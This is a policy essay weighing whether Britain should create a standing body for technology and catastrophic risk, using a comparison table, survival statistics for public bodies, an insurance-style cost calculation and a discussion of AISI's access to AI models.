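| Case | Function | Legal basis | Location | Powers | Access to information | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's risk officer, office and institute (2021) | Coordinate departments, with a separate audit | Not specified | Centre of government, with the institute outside | Assign risks to ministers | Classified papers, but nothing from companies | Never adopted |
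| Lords' Office for Preparedness and Resilience (2021) | Set standards and audit | Not specified | Outside departments | Report on departments | Not specified | Refused in 2023 |
| Hallett's statutory body (2024) | Advise and assess preparedness | Act | Outside government | Recommend | Not specified | Refused in 2025 |
| Frontier AI regulator (2025) | Regulate developers | Act | New or existing regulator | Enforce safety principles | Companies must show how they comply | Not adopted |
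| Resilience minister and officer (2026) | Coordinate departments | None needed | Centre of government | Press departments to act | Government papers | Awaiting a reply |
| Climate Change Committee (2008) | Advise and audit | Act | Arm's length | Recommend, and ministers must reply | Mostly public statistics | Open, but the Conservatives promise repeal |
| Office for Budget Responsibility (2010) | Forecast public finances | Act | Arm's length | Publish | Legal right to government information | Open |
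| AI Security Institute, AISI (2023) | Test AI models | No Act | Cabinet Office | None | By agreement with companies | Open, and moved in 2026 |
| US Office of Technology Assessment (1972) | Assess technology | Act | Congress | Its board could subpoena | Legal right to government information | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| US auditors' science team (2019) | Assess technology and audit agencies | Part of a statutory auditor | Congress | Recommend | Federal agencies' records | Growing |
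| US catastrophic risk duty (2022) | Assess risks every ten years | Act | Homeland Security, with no office | Coordinate the reports | Officials it must consult | One late report |
| US AI testing centre (2023) | Test models and write guidance | No Act | Commerce Department | None | By agreement with companies | Open, but no longer reports on models |
| Japan's disaster agency (2026) | Prepare, respond and recover | Act | Under the Cabinet | Recommendations that ministers must respect | Can require ministries' documents | Opened in November |

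No existing body in the table has both legal protection and access to unreleased AI models. The bodies backed by an Act mostly examine governments, and the two that test models do so by agreement.

The British proposals differ a good deal, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Some technology risks have no effective owner.
2. Departments spend too little on preventing them or preparing for them.
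3. A standing body would change what ministers and officials decide.
4. It would do so at an acceptable cost, without blurring who is responsible.

The argument needs all four claims. Someone who was 80% sure of each, and thought they were unrelated, would be only 41% sure of the conclusion.

### Risks without an owner

The claim about ownership was more clearly true of AI in 2021 than it is now. AI has since gained an institute, a minister who attends Cabinet and a committee under the prime minister. Some gaps remain. For example, ministers abolished the department responsible for the register of AI risks, leaving the register without an obvious owner.

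The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified a more serious problem. Under the voluntary system, nothing guarantees action when a public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own. Making a minister responsible for the danger, as Ord proposed, would not have changed that.

The claim is strongest for technologies that don't yet have an institute. In 2021 the Lords committee found no plan to use the new technology-scanning team in the government's risk assessment, and AISI has no particular reason to look beyond AI. The size of this gap is hard to estimate because nobody can list the dangers that fall into it.

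### Too little spending on prevention

Most governments can expect to leave office before any particular rare disaster happens, so they are likely to spend too little on preparing for one. Before Covid-19, departments left much of the work from their own pandemic exercises unfinished. The right amount to spend on technology risk is still uncertain, because it depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. AISI's £66 million a year suggests that ministers will pay once a technology has frightened enough people, so the shortage is probably worst in the years before that.

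If departments underinvest in preparing for disasters, as proponents argue, the new body will need protection from the same pressures. A Treasury that won't pay for spare hospital equipment, because any disaster will probably happen in somebody else's term, has the same reason to cut the body that recommended buying it.

### How long public bodies last

*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) tracks 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008. Governments ended 420 of them, at a median age of ten years. Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers and replacements as endings, reasoning that a new organisation has to rebuild its reputation. Their totals imply that about 7% of bodies ended each year, a rate at which half of any group would be gone in roughly nine years.

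Executive bodies, which usually have their own legal identity and substantial staff, faced about half the yearly risk of closure that advisory committees did. If an advisory committee had a 9% chance of closing each year, a similar executive body would have about a 5% chance, and its odds of lasting 20 years would be 36% instead of 15%. O'Leary (2015) similarly found that in the coalition government's 2010 cull of public bodies, ministers were five times as likely to pick advisory bodies for abolition or merger as other types. Hallett's body would have been mainly advisory, so its Act and staff would have mattered a good deal to its survival.

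Studies disagree on whether a change of government makes a public body more likely to close. Greasley and Hanretty found that a body was no more likely to close when a government with different politics from its founders took over, and O'Leary found no significant effect either. But *The Politics of Agency Death*, a study of executive agencies from 1989 to 2012, found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. How well an agency met its targets made no difference.

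The studies probably disagree because they cover different organisations. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies because these carry out a department's work and have less independence. AISI isn't formally an executive agency, but it is part of a department, has no Act of Parliament behind it and gets plenty of press, so it looks more like the vulnerable group. Even so, it has survived three prime ministers.

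If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a body that lasted ten years would have about a 10% chance of facing it. Most such bodies would therefore close before the event they were set up for, and the ministers who closed them would appear to have been right for some time.

### Are warnings acted on?

Good figures on how often ministers act on warnings are scarce. The US Government Accountability Office reports that federal agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. That is encouraging, but most of those recommendations are for specific changes to existing programmes, and acting on a warning about a disaster that has never happened requires much more.

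British experience with fire safety is less encouraging. In 2013, after investigating a fire that killed six people in a London tower block, a coroner wrote to ministers recommending a review of the building guidance. Ministers replied, as the law required, but had not completed the review when the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in June 2017. Proposals for a risk body often include a duty on ministers to respond. This duty is worth having, but ministers can meet it by sending a letter, without acting on the advice. The Climate Change Committee has had a similar experience with its reports on adaptation.

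Famous ignored warnings are a biased sample, though. People remember the ones that came before a disaster and forget the false alarms that officials sensibly ignored. When ministers act on a warning and no disaster follows, there is usually no inquiry to give anyone credit. Governments therefore probably heed warnings more often than the history of disasters suggests.

AISI has been most successful with faults that companies can fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Developers can often repair such faults quickly, and doing so improves their products.

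Andy Burnham's quick response to AISI's letter of November 2026 is harder to interpret, because he was already worried when the warning came. The Straits Times reports that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and the cyberattack on the benefits ministry had happened the previous week. On 6 December his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The warning helped to produce a committee and a diplomatic plan in a week, but no new duty on any developer.

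A standing body would therefore change some decisions, mostly cheap and specific ones. I would not expect much more from a body that could only publish reports, so the claim is only partly true.

### Cost and responsibility

Starting an organisation brings costs beyond its yearly budget. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, with up to £34 million on top for lost productivity. The institute complains that Whitehall keeps little information on what its reorganisations cost or achieve. The National Audit Office put the cost of the merger that created the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office at £24.7 million or more, according to Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG [machinery of government] changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*. Turnover among the new department's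 Grade 6 staff, who rank just below the senior civil service, nearly doubled.

A small risk body would avoid some of the costs of setting up a department. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions cost about £170 million, mainly because its staff received a more generous pay settlement. An office of 50 new recruits would have no old pay scales to reconcile. But The Guardian's *Labour’s new public bodies are likely to come at a high cost* (2024) quotes the Institute for Government's warning that even a new public body has "high fixed costs in terms of time, budget and leadership focus".

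A £15 million start-up cost adds £1.5 million a year if the body lasts ten years, but £7.5 million a year if it lasts only two, as the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills did. Both figures are small compared with the losses in question, so cost is a weak reason not to create the body, though a better reason not to keep reorganising it.

Responsibility is the more serious worry, and the Food Standards Agency is a useful test. In the 1990s the agriculture ministry both promoted farming and protected people from unsafe food. After scares over salmonella, E. coli and BSE, Tony Blair's government gave food safety to a separate agency, which opened in 2000. Greasley and Hanretty write that the coalition government considered abolishing the agency in 2010, but only moved food labelling and authenticity back to departments. When horse meat was found in ready meals sold as beef, the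 National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant Commons committee linked the scandal to those changes.

The agency's history suggests that a separate body can make responsibility clearer if it takes over a whole job, and that ministers can blur it again by splitting the job up. An auditor is less likely to blur responsibility because it takes no duties from anyone. The risk would be greater with a body that set standards, as the Lords wanted, or shared the planning with departments.

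### The insurance sum

Proponents often defend a risk body as cheap insurance. For example, a country with a 1% yearly chance of a £300 billion disaster would have an expected loss of £3 billion a year. A body that costs £20 million a year would pay for itself if it cut that loss by about 0.7%. It could do this by lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.993%, or by reducing the damage from £300 billion to £298 billion.

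The answer is very sensitive to the probability.

| Yearly chance of a £300 billion disaster | Expected yearly loss | Cut needed to justify £20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £3 billion | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | £300 million | 7% |
| 0.01% | £30 million | 67% |
| 0.001% | £3 million | Impossible |

If the chance of the disaster is below one in 15,000 a year, the body would cost more than its expected benefit even if it prevented the disaster completely. A larger assumed loss lowers that threshold, and anyone who puts a high enough value on avoiding human extinction can justify almost any body. The calculation is more useful for identifying what someone must believe to support the body than for settling whether those beliefs are right.

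Nobody knows how large the cut would be. Suppose the body has a 20% chance of spotting the danger in time, ministers then have a 25% chance of acting, and their action would prevent a fifth of the loss. Multiplying these gives a 1% cut, worth £30 million a year, and the body passes. If any one of the three figures were half as large, the cut would be worth £15 million a year and the body would fail. The cases don't provide a reliable estimate of any of them.

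Assessment also prevents nothing by itself, and acting on it costs money. If ministers respond by spending £200 million a year on backup systems for hospitals, the total cost, including the £20 million for assessment, is £220 million a year, and the package has to cut the expected loss by about 7% to break even. Backup systems might well do that, and they would also help in ordinary power cuts. But unlike an insurer, which pays out after a disaster whether or not anyone took its advice, a risk body is worth its cost only if someone acts on its advice.

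The £20 million could also be spent elsewhere. It is nearly a third of AISI's budget before its move. If AISI could use it to cut the expected loss by 2%, giving it to a general body that would cut the loss by 1% would be a mistake, even though the general body passes the break-even test.

The cost of false alarms should be counted too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British economic output. If false alarms prevented 0.05% of that, the loss would be £19 million a year, almost as much as the body itself would cost.

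The calculation omits risk aversion, which strengthens the case for the body. It treats a certain cost of £20 million as equal to a small chance of a huge loss with the same average, but people who buy insurance willingly pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin, and a government might reasonably do so too.

### General or specialist?

A general body would have to cover AI, biology and whatever technology comes next, and could easily end up with only two experts in each. Skilled testers are also scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. If a general body hired its own AI testers, it would probably take some of them from AISI.

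A general body could check preparedness without its own testers by starting from AISI's findings. This would work less well for judging the danger, because generalists who relied on AISI would repeat its mistakes. The body could occasionally pay an outside evaluator for a second opinion, if the AI company allowed it.

Specialist bodies cannot rank their own risk against others. Each also has a reason to argue for its own subject, while a general body has less reason to favour any of them.

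Narrow bodies may also be easier to close. The Apple and Pear Research Council, one of Greasley and Hanretty's examples, merged into the broader Horticultural Development Council in 2003, after the industry shrank and a review criticised its work. The broader council carried on. AI is unlikely to shrink like the apple industry, but a government might decide that AI testing had become routine and move it into another body.

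### Secrecy, alarm and capture

Much of a risk body's best evidence would be secret. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run some safety tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The testers can't show the public how they reached their conclusions without revealing that knowledge. If AISI reports that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, outsiders largely have to trust it.

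Parliament already scrutinises some of the intelligence services' secret work through a committee of MPs and peers, which reads classified material and publishes reports with the sensitive parts removed. A similar arrangement could show whether ministers had followed the body's advice, since this would rarely require disclosing how to make a weapon. It would work less well for preparedness, because publishing a list of hospitals with poor defences would help an attacker.

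Critics also worry that a body set up to find dangers will find too many. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, warned that disagreement among AI experts confuses policymakers and can amplify fear. They noted that AI researchers were already citing loss of control and political misuse as risks in 1972, and thought developers had long preferred forecasts of future risks to policies that could help now. An official body could give speculative forecasts more authority than they deserve.

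The Food Standards Agency offers some reassurance. In its early years it declined to endorse either ministers' claims that organic food was healthier or campaigners' claims about genetically modified food. The comparison is imperfect, because food scientists had far more evidence than anyone has about superintelligence. A risk body could still publish its shorter-term forecasts for others to score, and include sceptics on its panels.

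Capture by industry is the opposite danger. Janjeva and colleagues expected that, while experts disagreed, the loudest voices, often from industry, would shape policy around their own interests. An assessor that needs a company's permission to see its models has a reason to avoid offending it. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, and so would a broader remit, because a body that covered many technologies would rely less on the goodwill of any one AI company.

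Companies can also get what they want without capturing the assessor, if the government removes some of its duties. The Food Standards Agency had taken positions on labelling that retailers disliked, and labelling was one of the duties it lost in 2010. That doesn't prove the retailers were behind the change, but setting out a body's remit in detail in an Act would make its duties harder to remove quietly.

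### Three alternatives to a new body

Strengthening departments would be the least disruptive option. Ministers could appoint a Head of Preparedness in each one, as the Lords proposed in 2026, and enforce the common standards the Cabinet Office has just published. Responsibility would stay where it is, but departments would still be judging their own work. The Department for Exiting the EU struggled because one department can't direct its equals, according to Civil Service World's article. Technology departments also tend not to last, so expertise placed in one may soon have to move again. The Ministry of Technology lasted six years, the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills two, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology a little over three.

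Giving AISI more power would address the most important gap for AI, which is access to companies. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. Its proposal placed the regulator under the science department, which no longer exists. The government has moved some way towards legal powers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October ministers tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Reynolds rejected compulsory testing in December, but this may be consistent with the clause, because a power to test some models is different from a rule that companies must submit all of them.

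Reynolds argued that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. Recent events support him in one respect, because they show that Britain is easy to cut off. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it took 17 days to restore access. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes earlier American limits on access to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Britain had no testing law when any of this happened, so avoiding legislation did not secure its access.

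A body with legal powers would also need enough staff to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an American plan for compulsory testing in which the tester could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline. It concluded that such a rule binds developers only to the extent that the tester has the staff and tools to keep up. AISI could face the same problem, because it has about a hundred technical experts and several major developers release models every few months.

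A parliamentary body would be the best placed of the three to criticise ministers. If it were a science team inside the National Audit Office, like the American auditors' team, it would also avoid most of the start-up costs. But it would have no right to companies' test results, so during those 17 days in the autumn it would have known no more about new models than the ministers it was auditing.
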